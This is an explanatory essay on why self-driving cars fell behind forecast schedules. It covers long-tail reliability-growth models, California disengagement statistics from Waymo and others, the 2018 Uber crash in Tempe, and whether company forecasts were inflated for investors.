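This example scales down one that Koopman presented at a NASA workshop in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). In Koopman's version, both cars drive a billion miles and meet an unsafe surprise every million miles on average. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise and meets each about ten times, so with luck the engineers fix them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds and meets only 1 percent of them, so fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles. Koopman concluded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that driving, failing and fixing alone might never make a car acceptably safe.

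An engineer cannot tell the two cars apart from their starting failure rate alone. But the first car's failures soon become less frequent, while the second keeps failing in new ways about every 1,000 miles. The second car's team could fix a new problem every day and honestly report steady progress, yet the car would be about as dangerous as before.

### How the failure rate falls

The same reasoning works for any mixture of common and rare hazard types. Let t be the *exposure*, the number of miles driven in which failures could have appeared. A hazard type with rate r has probability e^(−rt) of not having appeared yet, and if it hasn't, it will cause r failures per mile. The expected remaining failure rate is therefore the sum of r·e^(−rt) over all hazard types.

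After a million miles, a hazard type that occurs once every 100,000 miles adds almost nothing to this sum, because the engineers have very probably fixed it. One that occurs once every 100 million miles is almost certainly still unfixed, but it adds only 1 failure per 100 million miles. A hazard type that occurs once every million miles adds the most, about 37 failures per 100 million miles. In general, the rate that adds the most failures after t miles is 1/t, because the slope of r·e^(−rt) is (1 − rt)·e^(−rt), which is zero when r = 1/t.

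At that worst rate, a hazard type contributes 1/(e·t) to the average remaining failure rate, so N hazard types contribute at most N/(e·t), whatever their individual rates. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction [of software]* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives this bound for faults in computer programs. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) repeats the derivation.

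With 1,000 hazard types and ten million miles of driving, for example, the bound is 37 failures per million miles, or one every 27,000 miles. A fleet would have to drive about 34 billion miles to bring that bound down to the rate at which people die in traffic.

The bound is useful because it doesn't require knowing how common each hazard type is, but it does require knowing how many types there are. Programmers can estimate the number of faults in a program from its length. No similar method exists for driving, where many hazards come from the world outside the car, and Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes the number of edge cases as infinite for practical purposes. When N is very large, the bound can be true but useless. For the car with 100,000 hazard types, the bound after 100,000 miles of driving is 0.37 failures per mile, although the car started with only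 0.001.

A more exact result requires assuming how the rates are spread. Suppose they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many hazard types occur between once per 10,000 and once per 100,000 miles as between once per 100,000 and once per million miles, and likewise for each rarer tenfold range. After the fleet has driven t miles, most of the remaining failures come from hazard types that occur roughly once every t miles. After ten times as many miles, most come from a group of hazard types that are equally numerous but ten times rarer, so the failure rate is ten times lower.

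In symbols, the number of hazard types with rates between r and r + dr is (k/r)·dr for some constant k. Multiplying by r·e^(−rt) and adding up over all rates gives k/t. Brady, Anderson and Ball derived this law for large programs independently of Bishop and Bloomfield, presenting the work first in 1996 and then in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability* (1999). They wanted to explain measurements showing that IBM's mainframe operating systems had become reliable much more slowly than a program with a few bugs would. Although each bug's chance of surviving fell exponentially, the failure rate of the whole system fell only as k/t.

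The failure rate falls even more slowly if each tenfold rarer group contains about 3.2 times as many hazard types (the square root of 10). Driving ten times as far then reduces the failure rate by a factor of only 3.2, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 times the exposure. The number of hazard types per unit of rate grows as r^(−1.5) as the rate r falls, and the failure rate falls as one over the square root of the exposure t. According to Brady and colleagues, the IBM data followed roughly this pattern for the more common bugs and were closer to the even spread for the rarer ones.

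The table shows the average miles between failures, calculated from the remaining failure rate, for both patterns and the two cars described earlier. All four cars start at one failure per 1,000 miles. In the evenly spread and heavier mixtures, no hazard type occurs more often than once per 10,000 miles, and just over 20 types in each occur between once per 10,000 and once per 100,000 miles.

| Miles driven | 10 common hazard types | Even spread | Heavier spread | 100,000 equally rare hazard types |
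|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 22 million | 10,000 | 3,600 | 1,001 |
| 1 million | No limit in practice | 100,000 | 11,000 | 1,010 |
| 10 million | No limit in practice | 1 million | 36,000 | 1,105 |
| 100 million | No limit in practice | 10 million | 110,000 | 2,700 |
| 1 billion | No limit in practice | 100 million | 360,000 | 22 million |

The car with 100,000 equally rare hazard types hardly improves for tens of millions of miles, then improves quickly, and by a billion miles it has overtaken the car with the heavier spread. Koopman's example is an extreme case because every hazard type has the same rate, which is unlikely on real roads. It makes a long plateau easy to see, but the equal rates also make the plateau end abruptly.

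With an even spread, fixing problems as they appear reaches any given failure rate if the fleet can drive far enough. The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* uses self-driving cars as an example to argue that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails at all, which is too strong as a general claim. A comment under the essay argues more convincingly that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate drops below some threshold, and that whether testing can get it there depends on the field. In the table, a company that needs 100,000 miles between failures gets there after a million miles with an even spread and after nearly 80 million with the heavier one.

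Measurements of software suggest something between these patterns. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) argued that the failure rates of bugs follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A computer reaches a line of code deep in a program only if many branches go the right way. The chance of reaching that line is the product of the chances at each branch, and products of many chances tend towards a log-normal distribution. They checked the idea on a program of more than 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency, and found that the failure rates of its known faults roughly fitted.

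The curves for large operating systems are very wide. Bishop and Bloomfield list seven versions from IBM and the computer maker Stratus with spreads between 2.6 and 3.5. At a spread of 3, about two-thirds of the bugs have rates within a factor of 20 of the median. Near the top of a curve this wide, neighbouring groups of bugs are about equally numerous, so the 1/t law is a good approximation. Progress is slower among the more common bugs, where each rarer group is larger than the last, and speeds up among the rarest, where the groups shrink. This would explain why the IBM data changed from the heavier pattern to the even one.

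Driving hazards may have a similar spread, because many of them are unusual combinations of ordinary things. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign, who may be a pedestrian resting or a construction worker directing traffic. The frequency of such a scene is roughly the product of the frequencies of its parts. The measurements come from operating systems, though, so this is only an analogy.

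### The cost of each nine

Engineers disagree about how much work each further nine of reliability takes. The Technium's *The March of Nines* reports a workplace saying that each nine takes as much work as the one before, and some technologists' claim that it takes ten times as much. The essay cites Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked on self-driving cars and counts their progress in nines. Under the 1/t law, both claims can be right because they measure different things.

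With an even spread, each additional nine takes ten times as many total miles. Going from one million to ten million miles adds one nine, and the next requires 100 million. In the table's even mixture, engineers fix the same number of hazard types for each nine, about 23, but they have to drive much further to find the rarer ones.

The time each nine takes depends on how fast the fleet grows. A fleet that drives a million miles a year needs nine years to go from one million miles to ten million, then another 90 years to reach 100 million. If the total distance doubles every year, it grows tenfold every 3.3 years, because 2^3.3 is about 10, so each nine takes 3.3 years. With the heavier spread, each nine requires a hundredfold increase in distance, which takes 6.6 years. The number of fixes per nine also grows tenfold in that case, from about 1,600 between one million and 100 million miles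 to about 16,000 for the next nine.

Even when the nines arrive at a steady pace, their cost can therefore rise steeply. If a mile of testing always costs the same, each nine under the 1/t law costs ten times as much as the one before. Investors, passengers or drivers who use their own cars have to pay for those miles. Annual mileage also can't keep doubling forever. A fleet that drives a million miles a year could double that figure fewer than 22 times before it matched the total that Americans now drive in a year. That is enough for six more nines under the 1/t law, but only three with the heavier spread.

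The Technium explains the effort differently, saying that a team can reach the next nine of reliability only by working in a new way, such as adding backup systems or reorganising the company. The fault-removal model instead assumes that engineers keep doing the same thing and make slower progress. A new method could bring faster progress than the model forecasts, though inventing it could also take a long time.

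### Fixes that fail or cause new faults

The calculation so far assumes that every fix works the first time. Bishop and Bloomfield's 2002 paper extends the bound to hazard types that cause d failures on average before engineers fix them. The bound becomes N·d/(e·t), so if each hazard type takes three attempts, the fleet has to drive three times as far to reach the same bound. Brady and colleagues mention a model in which corrections succeed 85 percent of the time, which raises the distance by about 18 percent. Failed fixes of this kind multiply the distance needed for every nine of reliability by the same factor, so under the 1/t law the next nine still takes ten times the exposure.

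Hazards that engineers can never fix are more serious. If they cause 1 percent of the failures of a car that fails once per 1,000 miles, the car will never do better than one failure per 100,000 miles, however far the fleet drives. The NASA paper *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* describes this pattern, in which the failure rate declines and then levels off. Koopman warns in an essay on edge cases that retraining a car's software may fail to remove a bad behaviour, as happened with school buses.

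A fix can also create a new fault. Suppose engineers have fixed 1,000 hazard types in the car with 100,000 equally rare ones. Together those fixes prevent one failure per 100,000 miles. If one fix creates a new hazard that occurs once every 100,000 miles, it cancels the benefit of all the others until the engineers find it. A team fixing rarer hazards therefore has to be more careful not to break the car's handling of common situations.

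New faults also weaken the statistical evidence. In *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argued that a company relying on road tests alone would have to reset its count of test miles to zero after every fix. Otherwise it could dismiss every failure as something it had already repaired. They accepted that engineering analysis could justify keeping some of the earlier evidence, for example by showing that a change could not affect the brakes.

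### Why rare events are hard to learn from

A programmer who can trace a failure to a faulty line of code may need only one example to fix it, but in machine learning one example is often not enough. Much driving software consists of neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer calculates from each example how to change those numbers to improve the network's performance, then applies the average of the changes.

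Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, showed why learning from examples works badly when few of them contain useful information about safety. Suppose each video clip nudges the system's settings during training, and one clip in a million shows a near miss. The nudges from ordinary clips cancel out in the long run, but if each is a random nudge of size 1, a batch of a million typically leaves a total of about 1,000. The near miss adds only 1, so the computer can hardly detect it in the total.

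Liu and Feng prove that if a share ρ of the examples is informative, the variance of the average nudge (a measure of its random error) is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the computer ignored the other examples. With ρ at one in a million, training would need about a million times as many examples for an equally precise result. The theorem assumes that the typical size of a nudge doesn't depend on whether the clip is informative, which Liu and Feng consider most realistic at the start of training. Once a network drives well in ordinary traffic, ordinary clips should produce smaller nudges, so the problem should be less severe than the factor of a million suggests.

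One remedy is to train only on the informative examples, but someone first has to identify them. Liu and Feng point out that the network needs recordings of near misses as well as crashes. Much of a crash recording may be useless if nothing dangerous happened until the last few seconds.

*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests a method for data in which safe examples outnumber dangerous ones by more than 10,000 to 1. One program discards the obviously safe examples, and a second learns to classify the rest. The researchers then refine the second using only sequences that end in a dangerous event. The method predicted danger more accurately than older methods in simulations of a moon lander and a two-legged walker. Both are much simpler than city traffic, so the experiment supports the idea of concentrating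 the data but doesn't show that it would work for cars.

The curse of rarity makes the fault-removal model look optimistic. A car might have to meet a rare hazard many times before its software learns to handle it, which corresponds to a large d in Bishop and Bloomfield's extended bound. But once engineers know that the hazard exists, they can create more examples in simulation or on a test track.

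### When one fix removes many hazards

The model also assumes that hazards appear independently and at constant rates. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black gave examples of events that affect many cars at once, such as a blizzard or pedestrians in Halloween costumes. These events can produce a *correlated failure*, in which many cars fail at the same time because they share software or meet the same unusual event. They also make miles driven a poor measure of experience, because a fleet of any size can drive a million miles in July without encountering Halloween.

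Rates also change when a company moves its cars to a new city. Brady and colleagues observed something similar in software, where a new group of testers often finds important bugs quickly in a program that another group has already tested thoroughly. The first group's tests had covered only some of the ways people would use the program.

A car doesn't need a separate fix for every hazard if it can detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation. If it detected nine in ten such situations and responded safely, for example by stopping out of the way of traffic, its rate of dangerous failures would fall tenfold. Koopman recommended this approach in 2018. In his more recent essay, he considers the problem of detecting unfamiliar situations far from solved, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they weren't trained for.

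The most important assumption is that engineers fix hazards one at a time. If the 100,000 equally rare hazard types in the earlier example came from only 100 underlying causes, such as poor distance measurement, each cause would account for 1,000 types and produce a failure once every 100,000 miles. Fixing a cause would remove all 1,000 of its hazard types, including those the car has never met. After a million miles, the failure rate would be about 5 per 100 million miles. Without the shared causes, reaching that rate would take a billion miles.

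The number of separate causes therefore matters more than the number of situations. Engineers can estimate the number of causes only by investigating why their cars fail, because a car's initial failure rate is the same whether there are 100 causes or 100,000.

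## What stopped the test cars, 2015 to 2022

Any company that tested self-driving cars on California's roads had to file a yearly public report of its disengagements with the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the state's vehicle licensing agency. The report had to give a place and a cause for each disengagement. After a company's first filing, each report runs from December to November, according to the DMV. The reports are a flawed record of the cars' failures, but they offer a way to check whether the failures that remained were rare and varied or fairly ordinary.

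### Waymo's disengagement record

Waymo has one of the longest series because it began reporting when it was still Google's self-driving project. The figures for 2015 and 2016 come from its filing to the state (Waymo, 2016), those for 2017 from its *The world’s longest and toughest ongoing driving test* (2018), and those for 2018 from Waymo (2019). For later years, the table uses press coverage of the state's data: *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data* for 2019, Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021) for 2020, and Hawkins's *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021* for 2021. The test mileage for the last two years is from Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts*.

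| Reporting year | Test miles in California | Reported disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (14 months) | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 | |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 | +312% |
| 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 | +9% |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 | +97% |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 | +20% |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 29,945 | +127% |
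| 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 | −74% |

Insurance Journal's *Fewest Human Interventions for Waymo’s Autonomous Car Tests in California* (February 2018) reported that Waymo's cars drove 5,596 miles per disengagement, compared with 1,214 for Cruise's. Waymo's figure had grown 4.5-fold in two years, or by a factor of 2.12 a year. Human-driven vehicles go about 301,000 miles between police-reported crashes, 54 times as far. At the same growth rate, Waymo would have closed that gap in 5.3 years, so a reader in 2018 would have projected parity with human drivers for 2022 or 2023. Urmson's rougher figure of one human accident per 100,000 miles brings the date forward to about the start of 2021, close to the deadlines Nissan and Ford had chosen.

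That projection depends heavily on the jump between 2015 and 2016. Projecting from only the latest year's growth, 9 percent, would have put parity at about 2063. On the steeper trend, Waymo would have reached 113,000 miles per disengagement in 2021, but it reported about one-fourteenth of that.

In *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022), the market research firm IDTechEx treated miles per disengagement as a stand-in for safety and an important input to its robotaxi forecasts. It found that the top three companies had more than doubled their figures every year since 2015, until growth slowed to 1.5 times between 2020 and 2021.

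The jump in 2016 also had little to do with difficult traffic. Under the DMV's rule, companies report two kinds of disengagement. In one, the car detects a fault in its technology, such as a broken wire between the main and backup computers or an odd accelerometer reading, and alerts the driver to take over at once. In the other, the driver takes over for safety. Waymo cut detected faults by 89 percent in a year, from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles, but safety takeovers fell by only 19 percent, from 0.16 to 0.13.

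Waymo's engineers had mostly made the equipment more dependable. This work was necessary and probably got easier as the hardware matured, but it is little evidence of how well the cars coped with other road users. Anyone who extrapolated from driver takeovers alone would have predicted parity with human drivers in about 2034.

### Why the measure misleads

Companies had a lot of discretion over what to report. Waymo's cars switched out of self-driving mode many thousands of times in 2016, and the company reported 124 of them. The DMV wrote its rule to leave out routine handovers. To decide which takeovers mattered for safety, Waymo replayed each one in a simulator and predicted what would have happened if the driver had done nothing, so the published figure depended on the simulator and the engineers' judgement as well as the car. Brad Templeton, who writes about driverless cars, pointed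 out in Brad Ideas' *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* that teams differ in what they report.

The routes also changed. In 2016 Waymo did the vast majority of its California driving on suburban streets in and around Mountain View. Its mileage in the state almost halved in 2017 because it was concentrating on Phoenix, according to The Robot Report (2018). A company could improve its score by staying on easy roads, and the law firm Fenwick complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020) that the measure rewarded this. Waymo had warned in 2019 that new territory and new skills would bring more disengagements. A change of that kind is a more plausible explanation for the 2021 result than the cars becoming almost four times worse in a year.

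The most serious problem with using disengagements to project when driverless cars will match human drivers is that a disengagement isn't a crash. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* counted 2,578 disengagements at nine companies in 2016, none of which ended in an accident. A human had taken over in each case, so this doesn't show what the cars would have done alone. Waymo's cars were level with human drivers in 2017 if one in 54 of its reported disengagements that year would otherwise have become a crash, and 54 times worse if all of them would have. The published totals aren't enough to determine where in that range the cars fell.

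The companies were open about these weaknesses. In 2020 Waymo said that the measure gave no relevant insight into what its system could do, and Kyle Vogt, the founder of Cruise, called the idea that it showed readiness for commercial use "a myth". Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) reported both remarks. Cruise's miles per disengagement had risen by 134 percent in 2019, so Vogt wasn't making excuses for a bad score. A year later, however, Cruise was publicising its latest figure of 28,520 miles per disengagement (The Robot Report, 2021).

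Cruise's disengagement rate was within 5 percent of Waymo's. Within three years the authorities had ordered Cruise's robotaxis off the streets, while Waymo was still carrying passengers. The difference between the two companies had not shown up in their disengagement rates.

### Causes of disengagements

The reports are more useful for their lists of causes. Waymo attributed 51 of its 124 disengagements in 2016 to a "software discrepancy", 30 to an unwanted manoeuvre by the car, 20 to a perception error, ten to a reckless road user and six to a wrong prediction of someone else's behaviour. The other seven involved weather, roadworks, emergency vehicles or debris in the road. In 2017, software, perception, hardware and unwanted manoeuvres accounted for 57 of the 63 disengagements.

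*Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025), a larger, peer-reviewed study of the whole industry, classifies 39,273 disengagements that companies reported in California from 2018 to 2022. The last column of the table leaves out "operator takeover" because that label gives no reason for the disengagement.

| Category | Disengagements | Share of all | Share without operator takeovers |
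|---|---|---|---|
| Operator takeover | 15,155 | 38.6% | |
| Planning | 6,822 | 17.4% | 28.3% |
| Environment and other road users | 6,352 | 16.2% | 26.3% |
| Control | 6,262 | 15.9% | 26.0% |
| Perception | 3,804 | 9.7% | 15.8% |
| Hardware and software | 878 | 2.2% | 3.6% |

These shares mostly describe cars that were far from ready to carry passengers without a human driver. Toyota's research institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz together account for 61 percent of the disengagements and Waymo for less than 3 percent, although Waymo drove more than half of the test miles in the state in 2018. Waymo's few hundred disengagements are better evidence than Apple's 7,696 for what problems remained after a car had learned ordinary driving.

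Neither list is enough to confirm the long-tail explanation, that rare situations caused most of the failures, because the categories mainly identify which part of the system went wrong. An unwanted manoeuvre could happen beside a loose horse or in an ordinary queue at a junction. In Waymo's list for 2016, only weather, roadworks, emergency vehicles and debris are plainly unusual circumstances, and they account for seven of the 124 entries, or 6 percent. Adding the ten entries for reckless road users raises the share to 14 percent. The true share could be far higher, because 101 entries are labelled only as software, perception or an unwanted manoeuvre.

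Some evidence suggests that common situations caused much of the difficulty. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) lists roadworks and rush-hour merging among the most complex driving tasks. It also describes unprotected left turns (turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow) as an advanced manoeuvre, and Waymo was still calling them challenging a year later. A city driver might do all of these in one trip. New Savanna's *80/20 strikes again* (2019), a blog post that reproduces much of a *New York Times* article by Neal Boudette, adds illegal turns and pedestrians who cross while the cars have a green light. Boudette wrote that researchers called these "corner cases", although they happen often in city traffic.

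Even a perfect log might not show whether common or rare situations stopped the test cars, because the answer depends on how finely someone describes each event. Suppose a test car passes a double-parked vehicle every ten miles. At Waymo's 2017 rate of one disengagement per 5,596 miles, it would pass at least 559 out of 560 of them without trouble, even if double-parked vehicles caused every disengagement. The one it failed on was probably different in some way. Perhaps the van's door opened just as a cyclist went by. An engineer could log that as a double-parked vehicle, which is common, or as a double-parked van's door opening into a cyclist's path, which is rare. Koopman gives a similar example of a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights. Each element is familiar, but few cars will have met that combination.

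The National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars between September 2016 and March 2018 in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, and in eight another vehicle sideswiped it. Once, the test car hit a bent bollard that was leaning into its lane, and once the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. In the last two, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stationary test car. Rear-end collisions are among the most ordinary kinds of crash. But another vehicle usually hit the test car, so we can learn less about the software's weaknesses from these cases than we might expect from their number.

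### The death in Tempe

The NTSB report covers a crash that was not on the list. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat. The car's data let investigators reconstruct what each part of the software did.

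The software gave every object it detected a label, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that went with the label. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

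| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
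| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, when she was about 350 feet away. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and each time it changed her label, it treated her as a new object with no history. It therefore never identified her steady movement across the road. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict her path, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or a cyclist would.

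Uber's designers assumed that pedestrians cross at crosswalks, so the software did not include crossing elsewhere among a pedestrian's possible goals. It could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it had kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to measure that movement. If either the missing goal or the discarded positions had been the only fault, the software would still have had some way to predict where she was going.

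Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. By then, the car could no longer avoid the collision without exceeding Uber's braking limit. The design didn't allow hard braking just to soften an impact, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

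Uber was relying on the operator to deal with such emergencies, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one, and calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to act. The crash also shows another weakness in counting disengagements, which is that a takeover 0.02 seconds before impact counts the same as a nervous driver's takeover well ahead of some roadworks.

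### Whether Tempe was an edge case

Some facts support calling the crash an edge case. It was dark, the woman was walking beside a bicycle with no side reflectors, and no pedestrian injury was on record for that stretch of road in the previous ten years. Bicycles rarely cross traffic at walking pace, and the software's changing labels suggest that it had trouble with the combination.

People crossing a road away from a crosswalk are not unusual, however. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company's operators told investigators that they occasionally saw people do this, and Uber trained them to expect it. At the crash site, a brick pattern that looked like a path ran across the median, next to signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing. The city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along that stretch one day in June, although a nearby concert probably raised the numbers.

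The Volvo's factory-fitted safety system could probably have coped as well. Uber had switched it off during self-driving because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The car's automatic brakes prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours the car. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

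The Tempe crash is therefore a poor example of the long tail. Uber's engineers had not prepared the software for the situation, but they could have foreseen it without more test driving. Critics and defenders of driverless cars often call any situation that a car handles badly an edge case. If the term is used that way, the claim that edge cases cause most failures is true by definition, however common the situations are.

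The repairs also applied to more than people pushing bicycles at night. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere, and to brake at once in an emergency. Keeping the earlier positions should help with any object the software can't label reliably, including new kinds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber already knew about the crash, so the simulation doesn't show how the new software would do elsewhere, but it does show that engineers could fix the known faults within six months.

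### How much work remained

Engineers who worked on driverless cars nevertheless said most of the effort lay ahead. Sacha Arnoud of Waymo said the last 10 percent needs ten times the effort. If he meant ten times the effort of the first 90 percent, a team that is 90 percent done has put in only one-eleventh of the total effort. Cargill's joke, that the last 10 percent takes as long as the first 90 percent, would put that team at the halfway point.

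This version, like the original, depends on what counts as 90 percent. Google's team finished its first 1,000 miles of interesting routes in about a year and a half. If that was the 90 percent mark, and the effort per year had stayed the same, the job would have taken 16.5 years and ended in 2025. The effort didn't stay the same, and nobody knows whether the mark belongs there, so this only illustrates how a team could be right to celebrate early and still be many years from finishing.

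In the *New York Times* article of July 2019, Bryan Salesky, the head of the driverless-car company Argo AI, said that Argo and many of its competitors had developed about 80 percent of the technology needed for routine use, but that the remaining 20 percent would be much harder. One of Argo's test cars had recently met a cyclist riding the wrong way down a busy street between other vehicles. Another had met a street sweeper that suddenly turned in a giant circle through an intersection, touching all four corners and crossing lanes where the traffic had a green light. Salesky called such events "not all that infrequent".

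New Savanna raised the possibility that the last 20 percent would take 80 percent of the effort, but Salesky gave no such number. He also divided the work differently from most people who quote him. His 80 percent was the radar, cameras and other equipment that identify objects, and his 20 percent included the software that anticipates what people will do next. Both stages are needed in common and rare situations alike, so better prediction would help with ordinary merges as well as with the cyclist and the street sweeper.

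The evidence for Salesky's division is mixed. In Kohanpour and colleagues' data, planning errors outnumber perception errors by 1.8 to one, as he might have expected. But Waymo attributed 20 disengagements in 2016 to perception and only six to wrong predictions. In Tempe, Uber's software failed to identify an object that its sensors had tracked for more than five seconds, so perception, the supposedly easy part, was not solved everywhere.

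Starsky Robotics, which built self-driving trucks, ran one on a live highway with nobody on board in 2019 and closed in 2020. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote an analysis explaining why progress might slow as the software improves. He argued that the better a model gets, the harder it is to find good data on edge cases that are new to it and the more accurate the data has to be, so the cost of each improvement rises exponentially. Image Sensors World's *Starsky Post-Mortem* (2020) reproduced the opening of the analysis, and a forum thread, *Nvidia eclipses Intel as most valuable U.S. chipmaker*, quoted the part about edge cases.

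Waymo's record shows how quickly failures can become rare. In 2015 it drove 424,331 miles in California and had 341 reportable disengagements to learn from. In 2020 it drove about 50% more miles and had 21, so each example took 24 times as many miles to collect. The same thing happens in the fault-removal model.

Waymo turned each disengagement into hundreds or thousands of simulated variations, changing details such as the speed and position of other vehicles. By the end of 2018 it had driven more than seven billion miles in simulation. Variations on a known event are of limited help with events nobody has thought of. Waymo also sent its cars to places it expected to be difficult, which exposes new failures much faster than more driving on familiar streets.

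Seltz-Axmacher went further and suggested that machine learning follows an S-curve, in which rapid improvement is followed by a plateau. His evidence was that Comma.ai, a driver-assistance company with 5 to 15 engineers, performed about as well as Tesla's team of more than 100, and that Starsky had tested trucks without a driver with only 30 engineers. This evidence is weak because the small teams might instead have kept up by taking on a narrower problem. He was also explaining the failure of his own company. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public later that year, so if there was a plateau, it was high enough to allow that.

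None of these accounts measures how much of the work went into rare situations. California asked companies what had caused each disengagement, but not how many weeks the repair had taken or whether it had also prevented other failures. The repairs on record give mixed evidence. Waymo removed most of its detected faults in a year, and Uber dealt with its known failures in Tempe through a few general changes, which suggests that many failures had shared causes. But Waymo's safety takeovers fell by only a fifth over the same year, even though it had a simulator, a large staff and a detailed recording of every takeover. That slow decline is the best sign in the test record that harder problems remained, but it would look the same whether those problems were thousands of rare situations or a few common ones, such as left turns, that the engineers had not yet solved.

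## Other explanations for the missed dates

Any explanation of the missed dates has to account for two delays of very different lengths. The first driverless service for the public opened between ten months and three years after the deadlines that General Motors (GM), Urmson and Brin had given. Large fleets were still far behind schedule in 2025. Most of the five main alternatives to the long-tail explanation fit one delay better than the other.

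### Forecasts made for investors

The most cynical explanation is that companies announced early dates to raise money or lift their share prices, without believing them. If so, their private estimates should have been later than their public ones.

Uber looks like the best example. Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn't believe in Uber's self-driving taxis* (2019) describes court files from Waymo's trade-secrets lawsuit against the company. Uber had forecast 13,000 self-driving vehicles by 2019 and raised the figure to more than 75,000 four months later, but nobody there had vetted the numbers. Three companies still put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise (2020), a law firm that advised Toyota.

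But the lawsuit also showed that Uber was just as optimistic in private, which suggests carelessness more than deceit. CarsGuide reports that an internal model from 2016 projected that driverless cars would be profitable by 2018, and that Uber was spending $20 million a month on them. FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019* traces the figures to an expert witness who was rebutting Waymo's claim for damages. Uber had a reason to stress in court that nobody had checked its forecasts, because Waymo's secrets would have been worth less if the forecasts were unreliable.

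Other companies also spent heavily. Google's project cost $1.1 billion between 2009 and 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech*. That shows Google expected to succeed eventually, though not that it believed any particular date. Better evidence against the cynical explanation is that most car executives in 2015 expected a commercial autonomous car to take a decade or more, even though they also had share prices to think about.

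A company can announce an earlier date than it believes, but doing so doesn't slow the engineering. Urmson's own date for large fleets was at least three years later than the one his partners had wanted. If commercial pressure typically made announced dates that much earlier than honest ones, it could explain the whole delay to the first service, but not why fleets were still tiny in 2025.

### A stricter standard for machines

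A second explanation is that engineers aimed to match human drivers, while the public expected machines to do much better. If this is right, companies had cars as safe as human drivers but could not use them.

The essay *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021) argues that the work grows steeply as safety approaches 100 percent. It compares the task to a football field with ten segments, the first 10 yards long and each later one twice as long as the one before, so the last is 5,120 yards long. The whole field would measure 10,230 yards, and the last tenth of the task would take half the effort, as in Cargill's rule.

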